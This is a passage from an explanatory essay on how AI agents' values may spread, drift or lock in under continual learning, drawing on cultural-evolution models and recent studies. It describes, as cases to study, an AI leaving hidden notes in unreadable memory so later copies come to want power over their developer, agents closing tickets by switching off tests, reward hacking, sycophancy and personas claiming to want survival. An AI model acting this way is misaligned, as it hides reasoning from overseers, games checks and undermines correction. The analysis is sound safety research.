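However, a model's character training still affects its reasoning. The same weights produce every step, so a model trained to be considerate will probably accept considerate conclusions more readily. Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of character training lasted through later reinforcement learning, but they didn't test whether the effects also last through long reflection. Herd worries that reflection may take a model far outside the situations its character training covered, for example when it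 reasons about how its values would apply if it ran the world. Whether the character holds in such situations depends on how well the training generalises, and the evidence on that is mixed.

Reflection might also make goals more stable. Herd suggests that an agent with several open-ended goals will eventually notice that they compete for its time and that future changes could erase any of them. It would then have a reason to set priorities and protect those priorities. If it did this while its goals were good, its alignment could become much harder to disturb. Herd once hoped this would happen by default, but now thinks it more likely that an agent would first examine which goals are really the most important and then protect whichever goals it settled on.

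### Why some values might spread

If many copies of an agent share a memory, one copy's conclusion can reach the others. Shared weight updates can also spread the conclusion, but only if they encode it. Updates from ordinary reinforcement learning may not, because people or a scoring program decide what to reinforce, and a copy has no direct way to leave a message for its successors.

Behaviour can spread between agents by copying, without any agent intending it. For example, an agent writes down how it did a task, and other agents read the note and do the same. *Machines vs Memes Part 3*, by a team at the 2022 AI Safety Camp research programme, argues that motivations could spread this way too, with power-seeking agents passing the tendency on to others through imitation.

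*The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* (Alex Mallen, Redwood Research, 2025) adds a reason to expect AIs to spread some values deliberately. If one copy of an AI comes to want something that depends on the distant future, it has a reason to make later copies want the same thing, because they can continue the work. A copy that likes short function names has no such reason. Values that aim at long-term influence are therefore especially likely to spread, even if they start out very rare, and Mallen thinks many of them are dangerous.

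In Mallen's example, an AI mildly disagrees, in some contexts, with how its developer handles the welfare of AI systems. Occasionally it leaves a note about this in a memory that people can't read, to make later copies care more. As these notes accumulate, the concern grows stronger and more common, until some copies want to take power over the developer. Mallen says the AI's motives might even be justifiable.

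Some simple arithmetic shows why the intention to spread could matter. Let R be the average number of later sessions that adopt a value because of one session that holds it:

R = w × n × a

where w is the chance that the session leaves a note about the value, n is the number of later sessions that read the note, and a is the share of those that adopt the value. Suppose 20 sessions read each note and 10% of readers adopt what it recommends. If copies with a harmless quirk mention it in 2% of sessions, R is 0.04 and the quirk stays about as rare as it was. If copies with a long-term aim promote it in 60% of sessions, R is 1.2. Each round then has 20% more of these sessions than the last, and after ten rounds one session has become about six. The numbers are invented, but whether R is above or below 1 decides whether a rare value dies out or grows.

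The same arithmetic shows that a value can spread without anyone promoting it. If a shortcut closes tickets quickly, agents may record it in 30% of sessions, and half of the readers may adopt it because it works. With 20 readers, R is 3. A memory system built to spread useful lessons can also spread bad habits that look useful.

This is close to a critic's objection in the comments on *The case for countermeasures*. The critic expects selection among written memories to be gentler than reinforcement learning, so if training hasn't produced a power-seeking model, memories probably won't either. Habits that bring quick rewards should also outcompete long-term aims, because a memory system can test a habit many times before a long-term plan succeeds once. The critic therefore expects sloppy work and cheating to spread in the near term, rather than a desire for power.

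Mallen replies that a model has little reason to think beyond a training exercise, because the exercise ends and its results disappear. In deployment the project continues, so an agent that cares about the project has a reason to protect its aims from the next update. He thinks the dangerous goal might come from an unusually ambitious task or from reflection, and then persist because the agents that hold it try to preserve it. He doesn't expect selection to produce it. The critic grants that long-term thinking is more natural in deployment, but doubts that any written note could turn a current model into a schemer while its weights stay fixed.

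For text memories, the available evidence fits the critic's view better. Zhao and colleagues found that agents with memories did more harm mainly because they had learned how to complete tasks, and Shao and colleagues' agents copied shortcuts that had earned good ratings. The agents didn't need a long-term aim in either case. Memories that nobody can read, or shared updates to weights, could behave differently, but there is little evidence about either. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that the different kinds of change could also build on one another. Ordinary training might give an agent a bad goal that appears only in some contexts, reflection might turn it into a general one, and a shared memory might pass it on to other agents.

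### Grok and the travelling personas

A case that often comes up in discussions of spread is Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. For a period in July 2025, it repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler". In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* (2026), Mallen treats this as an example of a stray character trait that spread during deployment through public posts. In a public apology in July 2025, xAI said that an update to code outside the language model had left Grok prone to echo users' posts, including extremist ones, for 16 hours.

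Both accounts could be true, since the posts that Grok echoed might have included discussion of its own earlier answers. But a fault that affects every copy at once can make them behave alike even if no copy influences another. Telling the two explanations apart would require running the same faulty code with and without access to the earlier posts. We also can't infer much from the name about what Grok was aiming at, if anything.

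The other case involves personas that users carried from one chat to another. Herd describes one called Nova, which appeared mainly in conversations with GPT-4o. As Nova, the model claimed to be conscious and to want to survive. In mid-March 2025, a moderator of the forum LessWrong reported 10 to 20 submissions a day inspired by Nova or something similar. Adele Lopez later wrote about a wider group of "spiral personas", which encouraged users to bring them back in new chats. They also encouraged users to post text defining the persona online and to share "seed prompts" intended to help other people produce the same persona.

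These reports show that a page of text can recreate a persona in a fresh chat, and that some people will pass such text on. They don't show how common this was, because the moderator counted forum submissions, not conversations with the model. They also don't show that the model had acquired a goal. A language model will play many characters if it is given text describing them, and a character who wants to survive will naturally ask for help. Herd accepts that much of what happened was the model playing a suggested role, and says that such anecdotes aren't data. It was also people who passed the text on, so their interest in a persona may have mattered more than anything the persona asked for.

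Mallen called the risk of spread through memory "currently speculative" in 2025, noting that there were no clear examples. In the 2026 essay, which mainly criticises AI companies for leaving spread out of their risk reports, he considers deployment the most plausible near-term route to a model that is consistently hostile to its developers. He still considers this quite unlikely with the models of the time, because they were unreliable and bad at stealth and long-term planning. Those weaknesses hinder deliberate spread much more than the simple copying of a bad shortcut. Mallen expects the risk to grow as models improve and as companies let them carry more information between tasks.

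## Iterated learning: when a long chain of updates forgets where it began

A value that passes from one copy of an agent to another may change a little at each step. After enough steps, the first copy's values may no longer matter, because the result depends only on how the copies learn. This idea comes from the study of cultural evolution, which examines how habits, beliefs and skills change as people learn them from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) traces the modern field to work that Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman, and Boyd and Richerson, began in the 1970s and early 1980s. Culture changes partly through selection, as when cooks keep making the recipes that turn out well, and partly through the way people reconstruct what they have seen. For example, someone who tastes a dal and tries to make it at home will fill the gaps with what they already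 know about Indian cooking, so many cooks may end up with similar dishes although nobody copied a recipe exactly. Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues argue in *Machine Culture* that AI systems now also take part in cultural evolution, because they produce, pass on and select what others learn from.

Iterated learning is a simple model of this process, in which each learner in a chain learns only from what the previous learner produced. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before the learner has seen any data, and uses Bayes's rule to update it to a posterior, which takes the data into account. Suppose that all the learners have the same prior and that each one samples its hypothesis from its posterior, so that it adopts a hypothesis with posterior probability 0.7 in 70% of cases. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved in *Language Evolution by Iterated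 Learning With Bayesian Agents* that, as such a chain grows longer, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever the first learner believed.

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to cover everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including experience in other areas, so a prior doesn't have to be innate or even a belief. In a language model, it could include the network's design and everything the model learned in pretraining.

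### Asking or editing

Suppose each version of a coding assistant learns from the version before it. When a request is unclear, a version's rule is either to ask the programmer first or to edit the code without asking. Every version starts with a prior of 0.8 for editing and 0.2 for asking. It then sees one decision by its predecessor, which fits the predecessor's rule 90% of the time.

If the new version sees its predecessor ask, the posterior probability of the asking rule is

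0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.692

If it sees its predecessor edit, the probability is

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.027

A predecessor with the asking rule asks 90% of the time, so its successor adopts the same rule with probability 0.9 × 0.692 + 0.1 × 0.027 = 0.626. A predecessor with the editing rule asks only 10% of the time, so its successor adopts the asking rule with probability 0.1 × 0.692 + 0.9 × 0.027 = 0.094. The difference, 0.532, is the amount of influence that one version's rule has on the next. If pₙ is the probability that version *n* has the asking rule, then

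pₙ₊₁ = 0.094 + 0.532 pₙ

This leaves the probability unchanged only when it equals 0.2, which is the prior. Each step multiplies the distance from 0.2 by 0.532. A chain that begins certain of asking starts 0.8 away, so after *n* steps

pₙ = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.532ⁿ

| Steps | Probability of asking, if the first version asks | Probability of asking, if the first version edits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
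| 1 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The chain settles at the prior because a Bayesian learner's posteriors, averaged over the data it expects, always give back the prior. If the predecessor's rule is drawn from the prior, its decisions come up exactly as often as the learner expects, so the average posterior is again the prior. The first version's rule enters the chain only at the start, and its influence fades as each new learner applies the prior again.

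The theorem predicts only the proportion of versions that have each rule. After ten steps, about one version in five still has the asking rule, so an auditor would have to test a particular version to find out which rule it has.

The theorem also requires that the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other. If every decision fitted the predecessor's rule, each version would copy its predecessor perfectly and the chain would always keep its starting rule. If decisions fit 99% of the time, the chain still moves toward the prior, but it takes about fifty steps to get as close as it got in five before. Longer training also helps preserve the starting rule. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, proved that a chain can keep its original hypothesis indefinitely, with probability as close to 1 as we like, if each learner sees slightly more data than the last. The amount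 has to grow only with the logarithm of the learner's position in the chain, so going from the hundredth learner to the thousandth requires the same increase as going from the tenth to the hundredth.

### Picking the most probable hypothesis

The outcome changes if each learner adopts the most probable hypothesis instead of sampling. A version that sees its predecessor ask gives the asking rule a probability of 0.692, so it always adopts that rule, and one that sees its predecessor edit always adopts the editing rule. The prior now has no effect, and the rule changes only when the predecessor's decision doesn't fit its own rule, which happens 10% of the time. If the chain starts with the asking rule, the probability that it has that rule after n updates is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8ⁿ, which approaches 0.5 as n grows.

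But if decisions fitted the rule less than 80% of the time, a single decision could never outweigh the prior, and every version after the first would edit. So the same prior can completely determine the outcome or have no influence on it, depending on how noisy the data are. Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent can be interpreted as a search for the most probable hypothesis. Real models might therefore exaggerate their biases instead of reproducing them in proportion.

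There is some evidence of such exaggeration. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes chains of 300 generations in which each generation of ten small neural networks learned the meanings of quantifiers (words like "some" and "most"). The networks learned quantifiers with a property called monotonicity more easily. "At least three" has this property, unlike "an even number of", because "at least three dogs barked" stays true if more dogs bark. Under many settings, measured monotonicity rose nearly to its maximum over the generations. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) cites a similar finding in large language models, whose subtle biases grew as the models learned from each other's output, and argues that such text gradually comes to suit the models' preferences rather than people's.

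### Chains of people and chains of models

People's biases also show up when they copy from one another in a chain. Chazelle and Wang recount a 1932 demonstration by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who showed someone a picture of an owl and asked them to draw it from memory. The next person saw only that drawing and redrew it from memory, and after 20 people the owl had become a cat.

They also describe a more controlled experiment, in which students learned how one quantity depended on another and their test answers became the training examples for the next student. Of 32 chains of nine students, 28 converged on a rising straight line, including chains that began with a falling line or random points. Three converged on a falling line, and one hadn't settled by the end. These results fit a prior that strongly favours rising lines without ruling out falling ones.

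An early experiment with language models, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024), gave a model a text written by a person and told it to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Another copy of the model received the result with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. The researchers ran five chains for every combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts. They measured each text's toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, and then fitted a line to the results:

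final value = I + s × starting value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the whole chain many times would bring the value to I / (1 − s). Perez and colleagues treat this value as the position of an attractor and define the attractor's strength as 1 − s, so a strength of 1 means the starting text has no effect on the final value.

By this measure, every combination had an attractor. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and quickly fell to nearly zero. Attractors were also stronger when the instruction left more freedom, and were strongest for "continue" and weakest for "rephrase". Post-training moved some attractors toward shorter and more difficult texts. A one-step test could be misleading. When asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral-7B was less toxic than Llama3-8B at first, but after nine steps the Llama model was much less toxic.

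The method fits a straight line, so it can reveal only one attractor. In two Llama models, positivity formed two separate clusters, which might mean there were two attractors. Perez and colleagues avoid calling attractors priors because they don't want to assume that language models have priors the way people do. None of the models learned anything between steps, so these chains are more like agents passing notes to each other than a model that retrains.

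### Ten generations of self-training

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied retraining directly, using two models with 7 billion weights each. Each generation wrote 50,000 passages, and the next generation trained on them. Earlier research had found that this leads to model collapse, in which output becomes less and less varied. Guo and colleagues used iterated learning to predict what would disappear first.

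Rare forms were the most likely to disappear. After ten generations, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept only 32% of their original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context tended to disappear early. Verbs also became more regular. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived until the tenth.

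Compositionality rose for three generations and then fell well below its starting point. Guo and colleagues measured it as the correlation between how similar two sentences are in meaning and how similar they are in structure. They also tried keeping only the 70% of passages that a larger model judged most useful. That model tested whether a reader could answer questions from a passage, whether the passage was consistent and whether it could be summarised faithfully. The table shows the results for one of the models.

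| Generation | All passages | Most useful 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Keeping a random 70% of the passages gave 0.33 at the tenth generation, so the choice of passages, rather than the smaller amount of text, preserved compositionality. Guo and colleagues suggest that a chain of learners favours language that is easy to learn, and that only pressure to communicate keeps that language expressive.

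They repeated the experiment with artificial starting texts whose grammar was completely regular. Compositionality began at 0.52, rose to 0.54, then fell to 0.33. Two chains that started 0.11 apart ended 0.02 apart, as we would expect if a chain forgets where it began. But an auditor who stopped after three generations would have seen compositionality rising and might have predicted that it would keep rising.

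A chain can also lose variety without being biased towards anything. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, analyses simple text models that reproduce the frequencies in the text they learn from. On average, a rare form's frequency stays the same, but chance can eliminate it. A form with frequency *p* has a probability of (1 − p)ᴹ of being absent from M samples, so one that makes up a thousandth of the text has a 37% chance of missing from a batch of 1,000. If the form is missing and the new batch replaces all the old text, it can't return, because these models only produce forms they have seen. Which of many possible end points the chain reaches depends on chance and the starting frequencies. A Bayesian learner's prior, by contrast, can bring back a hypothesis that its predecessor didn't hold. Riis also proves that filters that reward qualities such as correctness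 can preserve structure that unfiltered reuse would erase, which is consistent with the effect of the usefulness filter.

### What this suggests about motivations

If motivations behave the same way, a system that keeps training on its own output will move towards the aims that its built-in biases make easiest to learn. Its long-run motivations would then be easier to predict, and a developer might run a long chain in the laboratory to find out where it leads. But any motivation the developer had added against those biases would be less durable.

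The starting point of each update determines which tendencies count as built in. Suppose that pretraining made the payroll assistant tend to agree with programmers, and that post-training taught it to report failing tests even when the programmers would rather not know. If every update starts from the pretrained model and learns from the previous version's work, honest reporting is only a starting belief of the first learner and may be lost along the chain. If every update starts from the post-trained checkpoint instead, the honesty training is part of the prior that every learner shares, and the chain will tend to return to it. The theorem can therefore give reason to expect stability as well as change.

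Differences in motive may disappear especially quickly. Suppose the two rules in the example lead to the same decision in 90% of cases, as two motives for asking questions might. Most decisions are then no evidence of which rule the previous version had. If the learners sample, the factor of 0.532 falls to 0.053, and a chain that began with the less likely rule holds it with probability 0.24 after one step. If they pick the most probable rule, the rule with a prior of 0.8 ends up with a share of about 99%.

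However, *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026), a survey, cites research in which behavioural traits passed from one model to another through generated data that didn't openly express them. A motive might therefore survive in the chain even though a person reading the training data would see no sign of it.

### When the weights carry forward

Guo and colleagues restarted from the same base model in every generation so that each learner would have the same prior. Continual learning usually starts from the previous version's weights instead. Chazelle and Wang point out that experiments like Bartlett's fail if one person does every round, because that person remembers the earlier ones. A Bayesian learner that keeps its beliefs and treats its own output as new evidence also won't return to its original prior. It will become more and more certain of one hypothesis, and chance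 events early on can determine which one, as in models that predict a lasting dependence on history.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) tested how self-training affects safety when the weights do carry forward. In self-distillation, a model learns to answer as it would have answered with some extra context, such as feedback from a user. The updated model then serves as the teacher for the next round. The models initially answered the training requests safely, and the extra context was harmless, but over successive rounds they refused harmful requests less often. In one setting, the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose from 31% to 97%.

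Safety training was not durable here, but self-training doesn't always erode it. Neither a control version of the extra context nor training on randomly chosen harmless prompts did so. The experiment doesn't show that the models were returning to a prior. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report results from the point in training where the models were most misaligned, so we can't tell where they would have settled, or whether models with different starting points would have settled in the same place.

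### New data and active learners

A deployed system also keeps receiving data from outside the chain. Suppose that in the example, each version has an even chance of learning from its predecessor or from a programmer who wants it to ask first and shows this with the same 90% reliability. The probability of asking then settles at 0.49 instead of at the prior of 0.2, and the first version's influence fades faster. Outside data could protect a motivation that the developer added or push the system further away from it, so a forecaster would again need to know what the data will be.

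The usefulness filter preserved compositionality because text needs structure to convey information, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve honesty. A report that hides a failing test can still be clear, consistent and easy to summarise.

Goals also differ from the structure of language. Researchers can measure how easily a model learns regular verbs and use that to predict what will happen to irregular ones over a chain. There is no comparable measure of how easily a model learns to care about one thing over another, and none of these experiments tested whether chains that start from models with different goals end up alike. An agent's goals can also affect how they are passed on. The learners in the theorem simply act on their hypotheses, but an agent that wanted later versions to share its goals could choose outputs that teach those goals as clearly as possible, and clearer signals slow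 down forgetting.

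## Lock-in: when early acquisitions decide what is learned later

In a chain of learners that share a prior, the first learner's beliefs eventually stop mattering. In other models, early events affect the outcome permanently, which is called lock-in. The simplest of these models is the Pólya urn, which starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats.

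Suppose that when a request is unclear, the payroll assistant picks an old note at random, does what it did on that occasion, and saves a new note about it. It starts with one note about asking first and one about editing straight away. The chance that it asks on both of the first two unclear requests is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that it edits on both is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. In general, after *n* unclear requests, every number of "ask" decisions from 0 to *n* is equally likely. The share of unclear requests on which it asks will stabilize in the long run, but it could do so anywhere between 0 and 1.

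If there are already *a* asking notes and *b* editing notes, the final share has an expected value of a/(a + b) and a standard deviation of

√( ab / ((a + b)² (a + b + 1)) )

| Asking notes | Editing notes | Expected final share of asking | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.04 |

Many outcomes are possible at first, but the result is nearly fixed later. Two firms with identical assistants and programmers could end up with opposite habits, and we could infer nothing about the model or the firm from either habit. The order of the first ten notes doesn't matter, because the next draw depends only on how many notes there are of each kind.

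The economist W. Brian Arthur used urn models to explain how one of several competing technologies can take over a market, even if it isn't the best. Each buyer makes a technology more attractive to the next buyer, so a few early accidents can decide the winner. A complete takeover needs stronger feedback than the basic urn has. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, shows the difference with a simulation of five restaurants. Each new guest chooses restaurant *i* with probability

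pᵢ = (nᵢ + 1)^α / Σ (nⱼ + 1)^α

where nᵢ is the number of guests already there, and at each step every guest has a 2% chance of leaving. If α is 1, guests copy each other in proportion. Some restaurants get busier than others, but the leader changes over the evening, because the early guests go home and their influence goes with them. If α is large enough above 1, guests favour the busier restaurants disproportionately and one restaurant takes over. With two restaurants that have seven guests and one guest, the next person picks the busier one with probability 0.8 when α is 1 and 0.94 when α is 2.

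### Eight histories of the same songs

We usually see only one history of a market, so we can't tell whether a different product might have won. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) got around this by running several histories at once. Its website, the Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 people, most of whom came from a site for teenagers. Visitors could listen to, rate and download the songs. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split among eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world.

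The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the first version, the songs appeared in random positions in a grid. In the second, visitors who saw download counts got a single list with the most popular song at the top.

In all eight worlds of both versions, popular songs were more popular and unpopular songs less popular than among visitors who chose independently. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. The groups were indistinguishable and the songs were the same, so knowing more about the visitors or the songs would not have removed this unpredictability.

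Quality still limited the results. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among the independent visitors. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

A shared memory that shows agents the most-used notes first works much like the ranked list. If agents respond as the visitors did, such a memory might lock in a mediocre procedure but would be less likely to lock in a terrible one. That protection depends on agents being able to judge a procedure's quality when they try it. Visitors could hear whether they liked a song, but a trick that closes tickets by switching off a test may look excellent to every agent that tries it.

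Each visitor took part only once, so the history was stored only in the download counts. A system that learns continually also changes as a learner, which can affect what new lessons it accepts.

### Filters made of earlier learning

In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) argues that people accept new ideas largely according to how well they fit with the ideas they already hold. A polytheist can easily add another god to explain the weather, but a monotheist can't. Each idea a person accepts then becomes part of the filter for later ones. When people can't judge an idea by its content, they often judge its source instead, for example by whether the speaker seems to share their values. They also avoid passing on ideas that don't fit the image they want to give of themselves.

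Some things people learn have an especially large effect on what they learn later. Jansson's examples include reading, critical thinking, norms and goals. A goal such as becoming a writer affects which experiences a person pays attention to and how they evaluate them. Norms affect which claims people take seriously and whom they listen to. Jansson uses the term "metafilters" for traits that regulate how people filter what they might learn later.

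If this also happens in AI agents, an aim learned early could affect later learning in ways that preserve the aim, without the agent intending this. Suppose the payroll assistant comes to care about closing tickets in January. In February it might save a note about a trick that closes tickets quickly, but not a programmer's remark that the resulting code is hard to maintain. By June its notes would contain plenty of support for closing tickets, because that aim had affected which notes it wrote. Unlike value systematization, this doesn't require the agent to think about its aims.

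Jansson, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling cultural systems and selective filters*, built a formal model of the basic filter. It has 100 agents and a pool of 100,000 traits. Any two traits are either compatible (+1) or incompatible (−1). When an agent sees another agent's trait, it works out the average compatibility *s* between that trait and its own traits, then copies it with probability

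p = 1 / (1 + e^(−10s))

An agent with five traits, three of which are compatible with a new trait, gets a score of 0.2 and copies the new trait with probability 0.88. If only two are compatible, the score is −0.2 and the probability is 0.12. Changing one earlier acquisition can therefore make an agent likely to reject a trait it would otherwise probably copy. Agents also occasionally invent traits. They die after an average of 100 rounds, and newborn agents with no traits replace them.

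Even when most traits in the pool clashed, the agents built up sets of traits that were mostly compatible. They never got rid of every inconsistency, and a much stricter filter left them with almost no culture. Populations that developed separately almost always ended up with different sets. Many combinations were workable, and which one a population reached depended on its history.

Jansson and colleagues tested how long a culture lasts by letting populations develop for 200,000 rounds, copying each one exactly, and running the originals and copies separately for another 200,000. When most traits in the pool clashed, most pairs were about as similar after some 2,000 lifetimes apart as they had been at the split. When most traits were compatible, the pairs quickly diverged because the populations could adopt almost any new trait. The researchers compare this with Polynesian canoes, whose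 decoration changed faster than the parts that keep them afloat.

The model supports the claim that filtering can produce lock-in, but it doesn't test the claim about goals. Every trait has the same weight in the filter, the compatibilities are fixed from the start, and nothing acts as a metafilter.

### Long stability and sudden change

A few of the copied populations stayed similar to their twins for a long time, then dropped abruptly to a lower level of similarity and stayed there. Jansson and colleagues suggest that one cluster of mutually supporting traits had replaced another. They also say the stable cultures were not attractors and lasted only because they changed slowly.

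In Jansson's later account, sudden changes happen when tension builds up between the parts of a system. Astronomers who believed that the planets circled the Earth kept adding corrections to fit new observations, until a different model replaced theirs. In Sweden, people drove on the left in cars that mostly had the steering wheel on the left too, which made overtaking dangerous. The country couldn't switch gradually, because a few drivers changing sides would have caused crashes, so everyone changed on one day in 1967.

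How much a change disrupts a system depends on what else relies on the part that changes. A person can usually replace a peripheral belief easily, but someone who has always eaten meat and comes to think that animal suffering is wrong may have to rethink much else. The same intervention can therefore have little effect on a system far from a threshold and a large effect on one close to it.

An assistant with a growing list of exceptions to its rules might also reach such a threshold. But the historical examples are explanations after the fact, and Jansson offers no way to measure tension in advance. The examples are a reason not to treat months of stable behaviour as proof that the next change will be small, but we can't use them to predict when a large change will happen.

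Jansson makes more cautious claims about language models than about people. A model learns associations between concepts from text, and each word it produces has to fit the context. Safety training acts as a filter on what it usually produces. Jansson expects that models could preserve present-day norms by reproducing them in text that later models train on, though they could also combine ideas in new ways. But current systems can't evaluate and restructure their own knowledge as people do, and people still set the goals and make the final selection. An agent that chooses which notes to keep does a little of this selection itself.

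### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers often train models to be more consistent, for example by having a model write several answers and learn from the one it is most confident in. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested whether this strengthens flaws that a model already has. They gave seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, one of four flaws, then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the flaw again.

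The flaws were emergent misalignment, sycophancy, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly) and reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews. To make models sycophantic, the researchers trained them on conversations in which the model confirmed users' correct answers to arithmetic problems. The models then also confirmed wrong answers.

The table shows how often consistency training reduced each flaw. Activation consistency, one of the seven methods, trains a model's internal activity to stay the same when a prompt contains something that might bias it.

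| Flaw | Runs in which it fell, all methods | Runs in which it fell, activation consistency | Average change, activation consistency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | 95% | −17.2 |
| Reward hacking | 63% | 100% | −55.2 |
| Misleading cues | 50% | 30% | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | 10% | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens behaviour that is already stable and weakens behaviour that varies. Nearly all the sycophantic answers followed one template of agreement and praise, while the reward hacking took many forms. When a small and a large model answered the same prompts, their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

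These results look like coherence-seeking, but the control experiments only partly support that explanation. Training models on a single answer of their own, with no selection, also tended to reduce reward hacking and emergent misalignment, so those improvements didn't require selection. Selection does seem to matter for sycophancy, which fell by 0.7 points without it but rose by 4.2 points when the model chose its most confident answer and by 7.8 when it revised its own draft. However, sycophancy also rose when a separate reward model chose the answers, so a preference for agreeing with itself can't be the only explanation.

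Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models but hardly changed it in Llama models that had already been through post-training. Africa and Mani also cite earlier work in which consistency training made ordinary aligned models less sycophantic. Those models usually answered honestly when the prompt contained no bias, so the training reinforced honesty. The same kind of training may entrench a good disposition or a bad one, depending on which the model acquired earlier.

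That is encouraging for developers who instil good dispositions before deployment, though consistency training can have side effects. On a separate test of compliance with harmful requests, where 0 is the safest score, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The largest models, which were each run only once, showed more reward hacking instead of less. The study also covers only one round of training. To demonstrate lock-in, researchers would have to show that the more sycophantic models were also harder to correct afterwards.

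### When to expect lock-in and when to expect convergence

The payroll assistant's notes can show how filtering and outside data interact. Suppose that a share *m* of new notes now comes from programmers, who want the assistant to ask about 20% of unclear requests. The other notes come from copying old ones, as before. If *x* is the share of asking notes, the share can only settle where

x = (1 − m) × x^α / (x^α + (1 − x)^α) + 0.2m

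The table gives the long-run share of asking notes in a store so large that chance hardly matters.

| How the assistant copies | Notes from programmers | Starting at 80% asking | Starting at 20% asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion (α = 1) | None | 80% | 20% |
| In proportion (α = 1) | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Favouring the common habit (α = 2) | 10% | 91% | 2% |
| Favouring the common habit (α = 2) | 50% | 11% | 11% |

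With proportional copying, even a little outside data eventually erases the effect of the starting point. If the assistant instead favours whatever it already does most, the result with the same amount of outside data depends on whether the share starts above or below about 54%. More outside data removes the lock-in, but the assistant then asks less often than the programmers want.

This assumes that programmers keep sending notes whatever the assistant does, not only when something annoys them. The assistant could also give less weight to notes that conflict with its existing habits, which would reduce the effective value of *m*.

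Forgetting speeds up convergence when outside data keep arriving. For example, under proportional copying with 10% of notes from programmers, an assistant might start with 80 asking notes and 20 editing notes. After another 4,000 notes, the expected share of asking is 61% if the assistant keeps everything, but 21% if it keeps only 100 notes and deletes one at random whenever it adds another. Without outside data, deletion can make lock-in worse, because one of the habits will eventually die out by chance.

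The convergence theorem for iterated learning also assumes that learners are replaced by fresh ones with the same prior, whereas a system that keeps its weights never starts over. Jansson cites work showing that even perfectly rational Bayesian learners can continue to disagree after seeing identical evidence if they start with different priors, for example when one gives zero probability to something another considers possible. Copies of the payroll assistant that have learned separately since January may have different priors by June, and giving them the same data then won't necessarily make them agree.

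Replacing the learners isn't enough by itself to undo lock-in. Jansson and colleagues' agents were all replaced many times, but their cultures survived because each newborn learned from a population that already had one. Replacing every copy of an assistant with the January checkpoint would similarly leave a locked-in habit in place if the new copies read the old shared memory.

Learners are more likely to converge if they have strong built-in tendencies towards particular outcomes. *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* gives the example of children learning the word "red". Children who see different red things end up with a similar idea of the most typical red, rather than each treating the first thing they hear called red as the standard example. The filter in Jansson and colleagues' model has no built-in tendency towards a particular outcome. It selects for traits that fit together, and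 very many sets of traits fit together equally well. It is an open question whether motivations are more like colours or more like those sets, and the answer could differ from one motivation to another.

### The objection from design

One objection to applying these models to AI is that culture has no designer, while developers decide what an AI system learns. Gradient descent reduces an error that the developer defines, without needing useful variants to appear and spread. If the system has a bad habit, the developer can penalise it directly. *Genes did misalignment first* defends a closer comparison between gradient descent and natural selection, citing conditions under which they give the same results. Even then, it would still matter who sets the target.

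Arguments from biological evolution also need care because animals lose what they have learned when their generation dies, and evolution only slightly changes the balance of traits in the next one (Pope, 2023, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*). A system that learns continually keeps what it has learned, so its early lessons can affect its later ones much more directly.

Selective breeding may be a closer analogy for AI training than natural selection, because breeders choose both the environment and the traits they reward. Dogs are a fairly reassuring example, since people bred them to live with humans and many breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Developers also have advantages over breeders. They can adjust a model's weights directly instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and they can train it on concepts, such as a user's long-term interests, that no breeder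 could put into a dog's genes.

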